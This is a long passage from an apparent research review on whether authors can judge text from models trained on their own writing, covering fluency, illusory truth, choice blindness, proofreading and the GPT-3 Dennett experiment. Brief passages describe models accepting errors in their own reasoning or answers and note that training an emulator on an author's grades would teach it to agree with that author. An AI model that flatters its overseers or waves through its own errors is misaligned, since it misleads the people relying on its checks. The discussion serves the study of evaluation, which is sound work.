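So knowledge probably protects people more than the 2015 paper implied, though not completely. The dispute hardly matters for an emulator's most useful work, which is on problems nobody has solved. The original has no stored answer to retrieve for these problems, so K is zero and both formulas reduce to F + (1 − F) × G. Background knowledge can still rule out some bad answers, but the original has to judge the rest by working through the argument or relying on how the answer feels.

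### Judging accuracy from the start

Brashier and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to get people to use what they know. When participants first saw each statement, some rated how interesting it was and others rated how true it was. Those who rated truth showed no illusory truth effect later if they had the relevant knowledge. On obscure topics, the early truth ratings did not prevent the effect.

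Ye and colleagues' pooled results show the same pattern. The effect was 0.10 when people judged truth at first exposure, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.42 after an unrelated task and 0.47 after passive reading. They add that the protection from judging truth at first exposure appears to wear off after about two days.

A question about accuracy has to come while familiarity is forming if it is to help the original catch errors of fact. In a review for soundness, the original considers accuracy from the first page, but their familiarity with their own ideas formed earlier, over years of drafting, lecturing and rereading. They spent some of that time checking whether the ideas were right and much of it shortening sentences.

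Telling the original about the effect probably won't remove it. Ye and colleagues found that warning people that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether the warning came before the first exposure or before the test. Brashier and Marsh cite a study in which people failed to correct their ratings even after experimenters described the illusion to them.

Careful judging somewhat reduces the effect of repetition. In *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*, Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) told some of their 113 students to answer intuitively and others to evaluate each statement carefully. Half of each group also kept a string of characters in mind. Across all the students, repeated statements averaged 5.73 on a seven-point scale and new ones 4.28. The gap narrowed to 1.03 points for careful students with nothing else to remember, but they still called 71% of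 the repeated statements true, compared with 46% of the new ones.

### Familiar ideas and familiar print

In a second experiment, Garcia-Marques and colleagues used only new statements and made some easier to read by printing them in stronger colours. This time the careful students with free attention overcorrected, rating the easy-to-read statements as less true than the hard-to-read ones. People seem to consider clear print a bad reason to believe something and to allow for it when they have attention to spare, whereas they seem to consider familiar content a fairly good reason.

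*Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) compared how familiar content and visual contrast affect judgements of truth and beauty. Participants first read a set of trivia statements and later judged a second set. Half of the second set paraphrased statements they had read, and half were new. Half also stood out sharply from the background, while the rest were faint. Some judgements were about truth and others about how pretty the statement looked. In the second experiment, people learnt which judgement to make only after the statement had vanished, so they had to attend to both its meaning and its appearance. The table gives the differences in points on a six-point scale.

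| Comparison | Truth, first experiment | Truth, second experiment | Prettiness, first experiment | Prettiness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar content minus new content | 0.43 | 0.82 | no reliable difference | 0.16 |
| Sharp print minus faint print | 0.10 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Familiar content affected truth ratings more than three times as much as sharp print did, but sharp print had the larger effect on ratings of prettiness. Vogel and colleagues conclude that people can tell the two kinds of ease apart and give more weight to the one that seems relevant to the question.

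An anonymous reviewer objects to this kind of inference in the *Peer Review File* for the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues. Colour contrast may have weaker effects than repetition only because the experimenters chose a milder manipulation of it. Nobody has adjusted the two so that they feel equally easy, and until someone does, the results apply to these particular manipulations and not to conceptual and perceptual fluency in general. The difference in print was strong enough to shift the prettiness ratings by a point or more, which answers part of the objection, but the ratings don't show how the two experiences compare in strength.

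If the result carries over to research prose, the original's usual typeface and layout should matter little. Favourite distinctions, stock analogies and usual ways of dividing up a problem should matter more. The paraphrases in Vogel's experiments had new words, syntax and font, and people still believed them more. Editing the surface of an imitation, for example by swapping "feature manifold" for "embedding space", might therefore hide the author's habit without removing much of the advantage.

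Familiar concepts may lend credibility even to a claim that gets them wrong. Brashier and Marsh describe one study in which merely encountering a topic, such as the body temperature of hens, later made detailed claims about it more believable. In another, people read statements such as "crocodiles sleep with their eyes open". A week later, they found the direct contradiction, that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed, more credible than entirely new statements. They apparently remembered reading about crocodiles sleeping but forgot whether the eyes were open or closed. By analogy, an original who has written about a condition for years might accept a sentence that calls it sufficient when their own papers call it necessary.

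Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom found that after people had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera, they responded faster to the claim that *Falstaff* was, but believed it less. Unkelbach and Rom argue that repetition strengthens links between ideas in memory, and that a statement seems true when it matches those links, however fast people read it. Vogel and colleagues reply that response time is a poor measure of how easily people grasp a statement's meaning, and that matching a statement to what they already know is part of understanding it.

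The two results may be compatible if people notice contradictions while they remember the detail clearly and miss them once the memory has faded. An original remembers their own central claims well, so they would probably notice if one were reversed, but they might miss a changed qualification in a side argument from eight years ago.

### Surface and marks

Handwriting provides a simple test of whether ease of reading affects grades for whole pieces of work as well as truth ratings for single sentences, because an experimenter can change the handwriting without changing the words. In *On Writing Legibly* (2010), Rainer Greifeneder and colleagues found in three experiments that readers rated essays more highly when the handwriting was more legible. They also found that readers could control the bias under suitable conditions. Steve Graham, Karen Harris and Michael Hebert (2011), in *It Is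 More Than Just the Message*, pooled studies of the same kind and found that neater versions of a composition got higher marks for quality. Ease of reading may not be the whole explanation, since markers may also take neat writing as a sign of a careful student.

Originals will normally read typed text, so word choice is more likely to mislead them than legibility. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) took personal statements from applicants to graduate school and replaced some or all of the main words with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. The longer the words, the less inclined readers were to admit the applicant. Clumsy substitution can damage the meaning as well as the flow, so he also replaced words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers of the simpler version thought the author more intelligent.

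Oppenheimer's last experiment used faint copies from a printer that was low on toner. Readers who could see why the page was hard to read did not hold it against the author. They overcorrected and judged the author more favourably, much as the careful students overcorrected for coloured print. When familiar phrasing makes a text easy to read, the reader has no such visible cause to notice.

A long word is hard only for someone who doesn't use it, so a stranger may mark down an imitation full of the original's coined terms. If the original grades the imitation higher than the stranger does, part of the gap may come from the stranger's bias rather than the original's.

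Rhyme can have a similar effect. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Conjointly (?)*, Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) showed people unfamiliar sayings either in their original rhyming form or in a version that kept the meaning but not the rhyme. People judged "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" a more accurate account of human behaviour than the same saying ending in "unmasks". The advantage shrank when the experimenters cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. This caution was more specific than a general warning about illusions because it named the feature to set aside. A similar instruction for an original would be to disregard whether a passage sounds like them, although a rhyme is much easier to spot than one's own manner.

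Brashier and Marsh mention evidence that university teachers award higher grades in later offerings of a course, and that the judges of a television dance contest give higher scores in later seasons. They attribute both to fluency, on the theory that practice makes judging easier and judges credit that ease to the work. Better teaching and better dancing would also raise the scores. But if fluency is the explanation, an original who grades two hundred texts may grade the later ones more generously.

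### Making the text harder to read

If easy reading makes people less careful, harder reading might make them more careful. The best-known evidence is a 2007 experiment by Adam Alter and colleagues, reported in *Overcoming Intuition*. They gave 40 students three short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the students who read the problems in an ordinary font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, grey, hard-to-read font.

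In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer and colleagues combined that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people in total. The harder font slowed people down slightly but made no difference to how many problems they solved. The researchers also looked separately at cognitive ability, presentation format and setting, and found no circumstances in which the font helped.

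Other findings in favour of difficulty concern different tasks, so the pooled result doesn't refute them directly. Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2016), in *Making the truth stick & the myths fade*, describe an experiment in which more people noticed the error when the question was in a difficult font. Brashier and Marsh cite a study in which readers judged an essay in favour of capital punishment according to their existing views when the copy was clear, but not when it was hard to read. These are single studies of the same general kind as the one that failed, and it would be unwise to base a review on them.

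Even if a hard-to-read font did make people think harder, it would be a poor remedy here. Printing the whole batch in grey italics slows the reader equally on every text, so the original's own concepts remain easier than a stranger's. Printing only the imitations that way would make the original like them less for a reason unrelated to their soundness, and might also reveal which texts were imitations.

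### When ease is a good sign

People would probably not rely on ease if it usually misled them. Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2013), in *A general model of fluency effects in judgment and decision making*, compare ease to the cues people use to see depth. People cannot see distance directly, so they infer it from signs such as one object overlapping another or a texture becoming finer. They cannot perceive truth directly either, so they infer it from signs such as ease. They go wrong when they give a sign more weight than its actual correlation with what they want to know justifies.

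Rolf Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, make the case with Bayes' theorem:

P(true | easy) ÷ P(false | easy) = [P(easy | true) ÷ P(easy | false)] × [P(true) ÷ P(false)]

They show that ease is a reliable sign of truth if most of the statements people come across are true. Repetition makes those statements easier to process, which puts the first ratio on the right above 1.

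The argument can hold even when most of what people hear is wrong, but only if the mistakes are spread over many different answers. Brashier and Marsh point out that a statement such as "the capital of Argentina is Buenos Aires" has one true version and many possible false ones. Suppose only 40% of the answers someone hears are correct, and the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve wrong cities. Each wrong city then gets 5%, so the right answer is still eight times as familiar as any wrong one.

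One person makes the same mistakes repeatedly. An original who has misunderstood a condition in the same way for ten years has met the error in every draft, talk and conversation where the condition came up. Each person who would have corrected it may have done so only once, so the original has probably met the error more often than the correction. Ease then favours the error for the same reason that it favours Buenos Aires.

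Repetition can make this worse. Schwarz and colleagues report an experiment by Kimberlee Weaver in which participants heard an opinion about public open space either once or three times, with the three statements coming from either three people or one. One person repeating the opinion made it seem almost as widely shared as three people stating it. An original may therefore feel that a framing has general support when they have mostly heard it from themselves, and an emulator's restatements would add to that impression.

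People also learn from experience how to interpret ease. In one of Unkelbach's experiments, participants judged statements and learnt after each whether their answer was right. Those for whom the hard-to-read statements were the true ones later became more likely to call new statements true than repeated ones, the reverse of the illusory truth effect. An expert's feeling that an argument goes smoothly is therefore about as reliable as the feedback that trained it. An experimentalist whose smooth-sounding predictions regularly fail in the laboratory has had a lot of that feedback, but a theorist may have had very little, because the disputes in which they might have been wrong are still unresolved.

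On a problem the expert has never worked on, the argument from past exposure can apply to parts of the answer but not to the whole, which is new to the expert. If an imitation uses a lemma that the original has relied on for years and that many other people have checked, ease at that step is reasonable evidence that the lemma is correct. It is much weaker evidence that the lemma applies to the new problem. Applying it there is a new step, which may read smoothly only because the phrase "by the usual argument" has so often come before a sound conclusion.

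The other kind of ease that is evidence of truth comes from fit with existing knowledge. Unkelbach and Greifeneder note that a statement consistent with known facts is both easier to process and more likely to be true. This helps an expert more than a newcomer, because the expert knows more facts that a bad answer could contradict. It helps least when the correct solution requires giving up something the expert believes, because a fluent imitation that keeps the old belief will feel better than the right answer.

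An original could in principle be retrained by grading texts in their own style that contain known errors and then learning which were wrong, but the lesson may not spread far. Vogel and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rita Silva and her collaborators taught people that sharply printed statements tended to be false. When the participants then judged statements that varied in both print and repetition, they distrusted the sharp print but still believed the statements they had seen before.

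## People judging their own arguments as if a stranger had written them

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments that tricked people into judging an argument they had written minutes earlier as if it were a stranger's. Most of those who missed the trick rejected their own argument. Of the experiments on human reasoning described here, these come closest to blind self-review, and they are the best evidence that familiar wording does not keep people from rejecting a bad argument.

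The trick relies on choice blindness, people's frequent failure to notice that an answer presented as theirs is not the one they gave. In the best-known demonstration, Petter Johansson and his collaborators asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped the choice. The participants caught only 13% of the swaps as they happened and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made, according to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), which applies the method to people who choose between AI answers.

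### The covert swap

The first reasoning experiment went as follows.

1. The researchers recruited 237 people online and gave each of them five short logic problems. Each problem was a syllogism with an unstated premise, as in "Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal", which leaves out that all men are mortal. Participants chose one of five answers and wrote down why.
2. Straight afterwards, participants saw all five problems again. Each came with a reminder of their own answer and with a different answer and argument, supposedly from another participant. They could change their answer if they wished.
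3. On four of the problems the reminder was truthful, and the researchers had composed the other argument themselves. It defended the right answer if the participant had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if the participant had been right.
4. On the remaining problem the reminder was false. It gave participants an answer they had not chosen, and their real answer and argument appeared as the other person's.

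Participants judged the argument by choosing an answer rather than giving a grade. Switching to the answer the argument supported counted as accepting it, and keeping the answer they believed was theirs counted as rejecting it.

At the end, the researchers described the swap and asked participants whether they had noticed it. About half said yes, but only 32% of those could say which problem it involved. The researchers left out everyone who claimed to have noticed, so those who remained almost certainly believed that a stranger had written their argument.

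| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| **Among those who had not noticed:** | | |
| Rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| Rejected it when their answer was invalid | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected it when their answer was valid | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer before the swap | 41% | 43% |
| Had the right answer after the swap | 62% | 64% |

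The second experiment addressed two gaps in the first. People might have improved only because they were seeing the problem again, and the first experiment couldn't show how critical they had been while writing. So the new participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds. The swap came after that.

Writing the argument did not improve people's answers. Among those who later missed the swap, the share with the right answer to the swapped problem fell from 53% to 43% at this stage. They gave up 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, so they were no better than chance at choosing which to keep. When they saw the same arguments presented as a stranger's, they rejected far more of the bad ones than the good ones.

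These figures give a rough measure of how useful a person's approval is as evidence. While writing, people kept 76% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.95, so standing by an answer was almost no evidence that it was right. When they thought they were reading a stranger's arguments, they accepted 57% of the valid ones and 31% of the invalid ones, which made them nearly twice as likely to approve a valid argument as an invalid one.

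Participants rejected about two thirds of their own bad arguments, even though they were reading their own sentences, word for word, minutes after writing them. They had no warning that the text might be easy to read because they had written it. This suggests that familiar wording does not strongly protect weak reasoning from rejection.

### A change of label, with the wording fixed

The experiments compare how people treat an argument when they know it is theirs with how they treat it when they think it is someone else's, so the label changes but the wording doesn't. The worry about blind self-review concerns the opposite case, in which none of the texts is labeled but some sound familiar. To test that, researchers would have to compare a participant's disguised argument with an equally good one written by a stranger. Participants may have accepted some of their own disguised arguments because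 the wording was familiar, and the rejection rates can't show how many.

The rejection rates also include people who kept the answer they believed was theirs. Participants who had been wrong saw the right answer presented as their own, so they could end up right by keeping it. If people in the first experiment had kept the false reminder's answer 56% of the time, whether or not it was valid, the share of right answers would still have risen from 41% to about 51%. It rose to 62%, so only about half of the improvement reflects an ability to tell good answers from bad. The proportion was a little higher in the second experiment.

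Even that half may be partly due to the answer rather than the argument. When a participant's own argument was bad, the opposing answer was correct, and it may have looked right on a second look to someone who barely read the argument.

A follow-up by Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, removed the arguments. In it, 99 people estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw another participant's supposed estimate and could revise their own. On seven of the questions, the study presented participants' own answers truthfully. On these questions, people who missed the later swap moved only 23% of the way towards the other estimate, even though it was correct.

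On the remaining question, the researchers again attributed a false answer to each participant and presented the real one as a stranger's. Someone who had said 66 would be told that they had said 76 and that another person had said 66. People moved on average 39% of the way back to their real estimate, or to about 72 in this example. They gave more weight to an arbitrary number than to their own judgement because they thought the number was theirs. They had no argument to find flaws in, so some of the 56% and 58% in the reasoning experiments probably came from the same habit.

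Unlike the reasoning experiments, the follow-up also compared people's own disguised answers with a genuine stranger's, though only for numerical estimates. People gave their own disguised estimate more weight, 39% against 23%. Trouche and colleagues suspect the illusory truth effect, since participants had already entered the disguised number once. In a second version, the false answer was also a number the participant had entered, but for a different country. Both numbers were now familiar, and the weight on the disguised estimate fell to 26%. Any reasons people remembered for their original estimate would have favoured it equally in both versions, so they don't explain the fall. In a third version, the participant had entered neither number. The weight was 29%, lower than 39% but not by a statistically reliable margin.

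So familiarity did seem to pull people towards their own disguised answers. Believing that the other answer was theirs pulled harder.

### Who noticed, and how much they had to read

Leaving out the people who noticed the swap may have hidden some of the effect of familiarity. Participants who had answered correctly were more likely to notice than the others (64% against 41% in the first experiment, and 61% against 30% in the second). An argument presumably feels most familiar to people who remember it well, and the analysis dropped many of them, so those who stayed may have found their own words only faintly familiar.

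An original has no memory of writing the emulator's text, so they might miss more imitations than these participants missed swaps, yet still find the text very easy to read. Most of the women in the accent experiment similarly failed to recognize their own disguised voices.

The arguments were also brief explanations of one-step problems, each with a definite right answer, and the whole experiment took about ten minutes. A reader is unlikely to miss a gap in such a short argument just because the prose is smooth. The participants also had not developed a style of argument over decades.

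Another difference is that the participants in the swap experiments had a label, though a false one. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), human readers rated the logical accuracy of comments, some of which contained fallacies. They rated the fallacious comments 1.47 points lower than the sound ones when there was no source label, 1.28 points lower when the label named an AI, and only 0.42 points lower when it named a human. If this carries over to research texts, hiding the author should not make an original less alert to bad reasoning. It also makes disagreement with the argument's conclusion a more likely explanation than the label for the swap participants' severity, since they thought a human had written the argument and rejected it anyway.

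Relabelling a language model's own mistakes can also change how it treats them. In the maths tests of *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), the model Qwen-72B accepted a false claim in 83% of runs when the claim appeared in its own reasoning, but in at most 3.3% when it came from a user, a tool or a memory store. The researchers attribute this to training that rewards models for responding to outside messages and gives them little practice at criticising their own reasoning. The result resembles the one in people, but the cause is probably different.

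### Looking for errors in one's own writing

Research on proofreading is less reassuring, though it concerns whether people see what is on the page, not how well they judge it. Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, describes a 1993 study by Daneman and Stainton in which students spent half an hour writing an essay on student life. Twenty minutes later, some proofread their own essay. Others proofread another student's essay, which they had either never seen or already read three times in a clean copy. All the students knew that the experimenters had added errors, which were slips in wording such as "student like" for "student life". Those proofreading their own essay knew it was theirs.

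Students who proofread an essay they had just written found 20% fewer errors than students who proofread a stranger's essay they had already read. Students who had read the stranger's essay in advance found 7% more errors than students who had not. In a second experiment, students waited two weeks before proofreading and did as well on their own essay as on a familiar one by someone else.

Daneman and Stainton proposed that writers who know a text very well stop reading most of it. They take in an occasional word and fill in the rest from memory. Burgoyne remarks that nobody had tested this explanation rigorously in the nearly three decades since. But there is good evidence for one part of it, that readers miss errors in words they can predict. Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, gave students a 14-page life of Al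 Gore with misspelt words in it. Some read about the "solar sistem", where the second word is easy to guess, and others about the "cosmos sistem", where it isn't. Students caught more misspellings in words that were hard to predict. This was still true in a further experiment in which they read only to find errors.

In their research review *What impacts success in proofreading?*, Mouthaan and Vitello (2022) similarly conclude that readers are more likely to guess a predictable word from its context than to read it. This may hide errors, although there are few proofreading studies.

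The two-week result doesn't settle the matter in the original's favour, because the original can predict much of an emulator's text from habit, even though the text is new and they can't have memorised it. They know which example usually follows which claim and how the paragraph is likely to end, and that knowledge doesn't fade in two weeks. The words that carry the logic may be especially easy to skip. Burgoyne cites an eye-tracking study in which readers looked directly at 83% of content words, such as nouns and verbs, but at only 38% of function words, such as articles and conjunctions. Function words are also shorter and more common, which could explain some of the difference. Still, changing "if" to "only if" turns a sufficient condition into a necessary one, and a reader who already knows the sentence may not look at either word.

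### When familiarity helps a reader find errors

Several experiments have found that familiarity makes people better at proofreading. In 1983, Betty Ann Levy had people read clean passages several times before proofreading versions with typographical errors. They found about 10% more of the errors than people who had not seen the passages, and worked faster. *Proofreading familiar text*, published the following year, removed a possible flaw in that design and still found that familiarity improved both speed and accuracy.

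The errors Levy used were non-words such as "ahout", which a person could spot by scanning for odd letter strings. In 1986, Levy and colleagues therefore replaced words with other real words, such as "sale" with "sail", and familiarity again helped readers find the errors. Readers who already understood a passage could apparently compare its words with its intended meaning.

Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012), in *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, had 36 people write an essay, then search it and a stranger's essay for a particular letter. They missed the letter less often in their own essay. However, a person can search for a letter well without following the argument.

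How people become familiar with a text may matter too. Harris and Perfetti summarise work by Pilotti, Chodorow and colleagues in which typing out a passage helped people find misspellings in it later, but writing their own essay from its contents did not. A writer's familiarity with their own argument is more like that of the essay writers, because it comes from repeatedly putting the ideas into words. But the same group also had a computer program insert wrong function words, which a spell-checker would be unlikely to flag, into a passage each person had written and a passage by someone else. People were better at catching the wrong words in their own passage. The researchers proposed that an error stands out when the reader knows the surrounding text well.

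The writer had not made those errors. An original should likewise be good at noticing when an emulator says something the original would never say. A habitual mistake that the emulator copies from the original would not stand out in this way, so errors that an experimenter plants to check reviewers could be easier to catch than the ones a faithful emulator makes.

Language models have the same weakness. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports tests of six models that checked answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when it had produced the answer itself. The researchers controlled for differences in how lenient the checkers were and in how easy each model's errors were to accept.

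None of the proofreading studies planted a flaw in an argument. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, even ordinary errors of meaning are harder to find than spelling errors because the reader has to connect separate words, sometimes across several sentences. This takes attention, and background noise makes people worse at finding errors of meaning but not spelling errors. A missing step in an argument should be even harder to find, since there may be no wrong word in the text.

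### Whether the original agrees with the conclusion

Trouche and colleagues think that people examine an argument closely when they disagree with its conclusion and only superficially when they agree, whoever wrote it. They cite 1983 work by Jonathan Evans and others, who found that when people believe a conclusion, they accept more arguments for it and are worse at telling the valid ones from the invalid ones. In the swap experiments, the disguised argument always contradicted the answer that participants believed was theirs, so they all read it as people who disagreed with it. Students in the proofreading experiments had no such reason to disagree with what they read, and those reading their own essays could predict the words.

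An emulator that works well usually reaches the conclusions the original would reach. When the original already holds the conclusion, the review is more like the stage at which participants wrote and defended their own answers than like the swap. Hiding the author does little to change this, because the original agrees with the text either way. Hugo Mercier, one of the paper's authors, and Dan Sperber have argued that careless arguing does little harm in conversation because the other person will point out the flaws, but when the original reviews alone, there is no other person to do so.

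When the emulator reaches a conclusion that the original rejects, the swap experiments are a fair guide to how the original will judge the argument. The original should be much better at telling good reasoning from bad, but will also be harsh. In the second experiment, people kept 80% of their own wrong answers while defending them, yet accepted only 57% of valid arguments against what they took to be their view. If originals behave similarly, they are more likely to accept a flawed text that agrees with them than a sound one that doesn't. Training an emulator on such grades would teach it to agree with the original.

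On an open problem, the original may have no settled conclusion to agree or disagree with, which could be an advantage. The 2018 follow-up cites work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel in which people took account of others' opinions in a largely unbiased way if they had not yet formed their own. But few researchers come to a problem in their own field without leanings, and an emulator trained on their papers is likely to reproduce those leanings.

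An original who is unsure what they think may also adopt the emulator's answer. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people for their political opinions and secretly changed some of the answers to the opposite position. Participants corrected only half of the changes, and the researchers found that mistaken beliefs about one's earlier opinion, together with invented reasons for it, could change attitudes lastingly. Those participants believed the altered answers were their own, whereas a blind review never tells an original that an answer is theirs. An imitation that sounds enough like the original might still give them that impression, particularly if they read it before working out their own answer.

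## Models trained on one author's writing, judged by readers and by the author

In March 2022, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, then among the most powerful language models, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett to see whether people could tell its answers from his. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports that experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers only about half the time. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but the experts' mistakes are still instructive.

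### The Dennett model

Dennett gave the researchers digital copies of his philosophical work, and they trained the model on 15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens. They then wrote ten questions on themes from his work, such as what a self is and whether animals suffer. Dennett answered each one in 40 to 122 words before the model produced anything.

The researchers put the same questions to the model as an interview and kept the first four usable answers to each. They threw out answers that were too short, one that described Dennett's view in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select for quality. To remove superficial clues, they cut the model's answers to roughly the length of Dennett's and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

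Participants saw the five answers to a question together and guessed which was Dennett's. They also rated each answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like what Dennett might say"). The participants included 25 experts, most of whom had read over a thousand pages of Dennett, and 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, most of whom had advanced degrees in philosophy. Another 98 people came from an online research platform. Few of them had heard of Dennett, so they looked for the answer by "a well-known philosopher" and rated how much each answer sounded like a real one.

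| Group | Picked Dennett's answer | Mean rating of Dennett's answers | Mean rating of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

Random guessing would score 20%, and the researchers had predicted that the experts would score at least 80%. A score of 51% is what we would expect if the experts knew the answer about 39% of the time and otherwise guessed among all five options.

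The model did less well in the ratings. Experts thought its average answer was only a little like Dennett, and 9 of its 40 answers were never chosen as his. But it had four attempts at each question, and one good attempt was enough to mislead an expert. Developers who select an emulator's best outputs would give it a similar advantage. Schwitzgebel first reported the experiment in a blog post, *Results* (2022), where a reader suggested that experts might do barely better than chance against hand-picked answers. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would probably fall, but doubted they would fall that far.

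### The robot question

The hardest question for the experts was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether there is an important difference between a chess-playing machine, which for convenience we describe as having beliefs, and a human being, who seems to have them in some fuller sense.

Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they aren't autonomous agents and can't act on them. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts chose this answer, the number expected from random guessing. Eleven chose an answer from the model that said some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, and cited the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT.

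The most popular answer contradicted what Dennett had just written. The experts' choice was understandable, because readers can take Dennett's early work as an invitation to ascribe beliefs to machines quite freely. Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, because he does regard chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about where the pieces are. The experts seem to have compared the answers with the views they knew from his books. A model trained on decades of an author's publications can reproduce a position that the author has since qualified, and people who know the publications may find it more convincing than the author's current answer.

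Another eight experts chose a machine answer with a slip in its reasoning. According to this answer, people and chess computers differ greatly, but not because the computer represents its own beliefs in some specially wonderful way. A philosopher might want to deny the tempting view that the human has something extra, but hardly anyone thinks that the computer does. Schwitzgebel and colleagues call the slip a pragmatic error that few humans would make.

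Of the experiment's results, this one comes closest to showing that a familiar style can hide bad reasoning. Dennett was unlikely to have made the slip, so experts trying to identify his answer had a reason to look for it. But they had to choose one of five answers, and some may have noticed the slip and still found that answer the most plausible. The answer was also longer than it should have been, because of a miscount that Schwitzgebel admits in *Results*, and the extra length may have made it look more considered. Even if the experts did miss the slip, the cause could have been a familiar idea rather than familiar wording.

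Something similar happened with the question of whether people have free will. Eleven experts chose a rather bland machine answer that distinguished different types of freedom. Drawing such distinctions is standard among compatibilists like Dennett, who think that free will can exist even if physical forces determine everything we do. Eight experts chose Dennett's real answer, in which he told the questioner that asking for reasons is itself a kind of freedom, and that anyone who lost it would have to be institutionalised. One reader of the blog mistook this last remark for one of GPT-3's typical abrupt changes of topic. Another thought the joke about having a baby was so clever that it gave Dennett away. Evidently an author's real writing can look less typical of the author than an imitation does.

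### Likeness without soundness

Participants in the experiment judged which answer Dennett wrote and how much each one sounded like him, but not whether any answer was right. Schwitzgebel and colleagues treated the difficulty of telling the answers apart as an indirect measure of quality, reasoning that text experts confuse with a leading philosopher's is probably good. But a faithful copy of a bad argument would also be hard to tell from the original.

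The ratings show how much likeness depends on the comparison. One machine answer called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts gave it 1.20 for resemblance to Dennett, among the lowest scores of all. Online participants gave it 3.59 for resemblance to a real philosopher, higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. Neither score measures whether the claim is true.

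### First names and favourite phrases

Experts did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80% and 76% correct. Dennett knew both men and called them "Dave" and "Jerry", whereas the model nearly always used their surnames. Some experts and blog readers said afterwards that they had noticed this. On the other eight questions, the experts averaged 44%.

The author would be even quicker to notice that a model had got a friend's name wrong. Such a mistake can spoil the blinding without making the grades more accurate, because it shows who wrote the text but has no bearing on the argument. The researchers had standardised the punctuation to prevent this kind of guessing, but they missed the names.

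The model also used Dennett's stock phrases more often than he did. The researchers searched the answers for five-word strings that also occurred in the training texts. They found 124 different strings in the model's 3,240 words and 18 in Dennett's 745, or about 38 and 24 per thousand words. They suggest that the model may be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite patterns of phrasing than he was. A plagiarism checker flagged nothing as similar to the training texts, and most of the longer matches were generic phrases such as "to fall into the trap of", so the model wasn't copying whole passages.

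The samples are small, and Dennett was writing much shorter answers than usual. But if other models trained on one author's writing behave the same way, an author may find an imitation easier to read than their own new work. If the new work is better reasoned but less predictable, simply comparing the author's judgments of the two would then understate how much the author favors familiar style.

### Dennett's own verdict

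Dennett told Vice that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", but that a few were nonsense or obviously got his views and arguments wrong (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*). He called a few of the best "something I would sign on to without further ado".

Dennett's comments were not blind self-review, because he knew that GPT-3 had written the answers. He had also answered the same ten questions and would presumably have recognised his own replies. Knowing that an answer came from GPT-3 could have made him look harder for mistakes, or made a decent answer seem impressive for a machine.

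The author's verdict also combines two standards, whether an answer represents his views accurately and whether he agrees with its claims enough to sign it. Neither shows how good the reasoning was.

He did warn that readers in general involuntarily try to make sense of anything that looks roughly interpretable, and that this can mislead them. Critics of the next project made much the same point about academic prose.

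### AUTOGEN and the reader who supplies the meaning

In *AUTOGEN* (2023), Mann, Earp and colleagues describe three versions of GPT-3, each fine-tuned on the scholarly writing of one member of the team, and a fourth trained on the work of all three. The models drafted introductions to real and hypothetical papers from a title and an abstract. The drafts varied more in quality than ordinary GPT-3's, but the researchers judged many of them better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. A later reply to critics, *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, describes this evaluation as informal.

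Unlike the Dennett quiz, this evaluation concerned quality, and the evaluators included the people whom the models imitated. But a fine-tuned model could beat ordinary GPT-3 simply because it had learnt what the introduction to an ethics paper looks like. A more informative test would have each of the three academics grade unlabelled drafts from all three personal models. If each academic favoured their own model's drafts more than the other two academics did, the drafts' resemblance to that academic's writing would be a likely reason.

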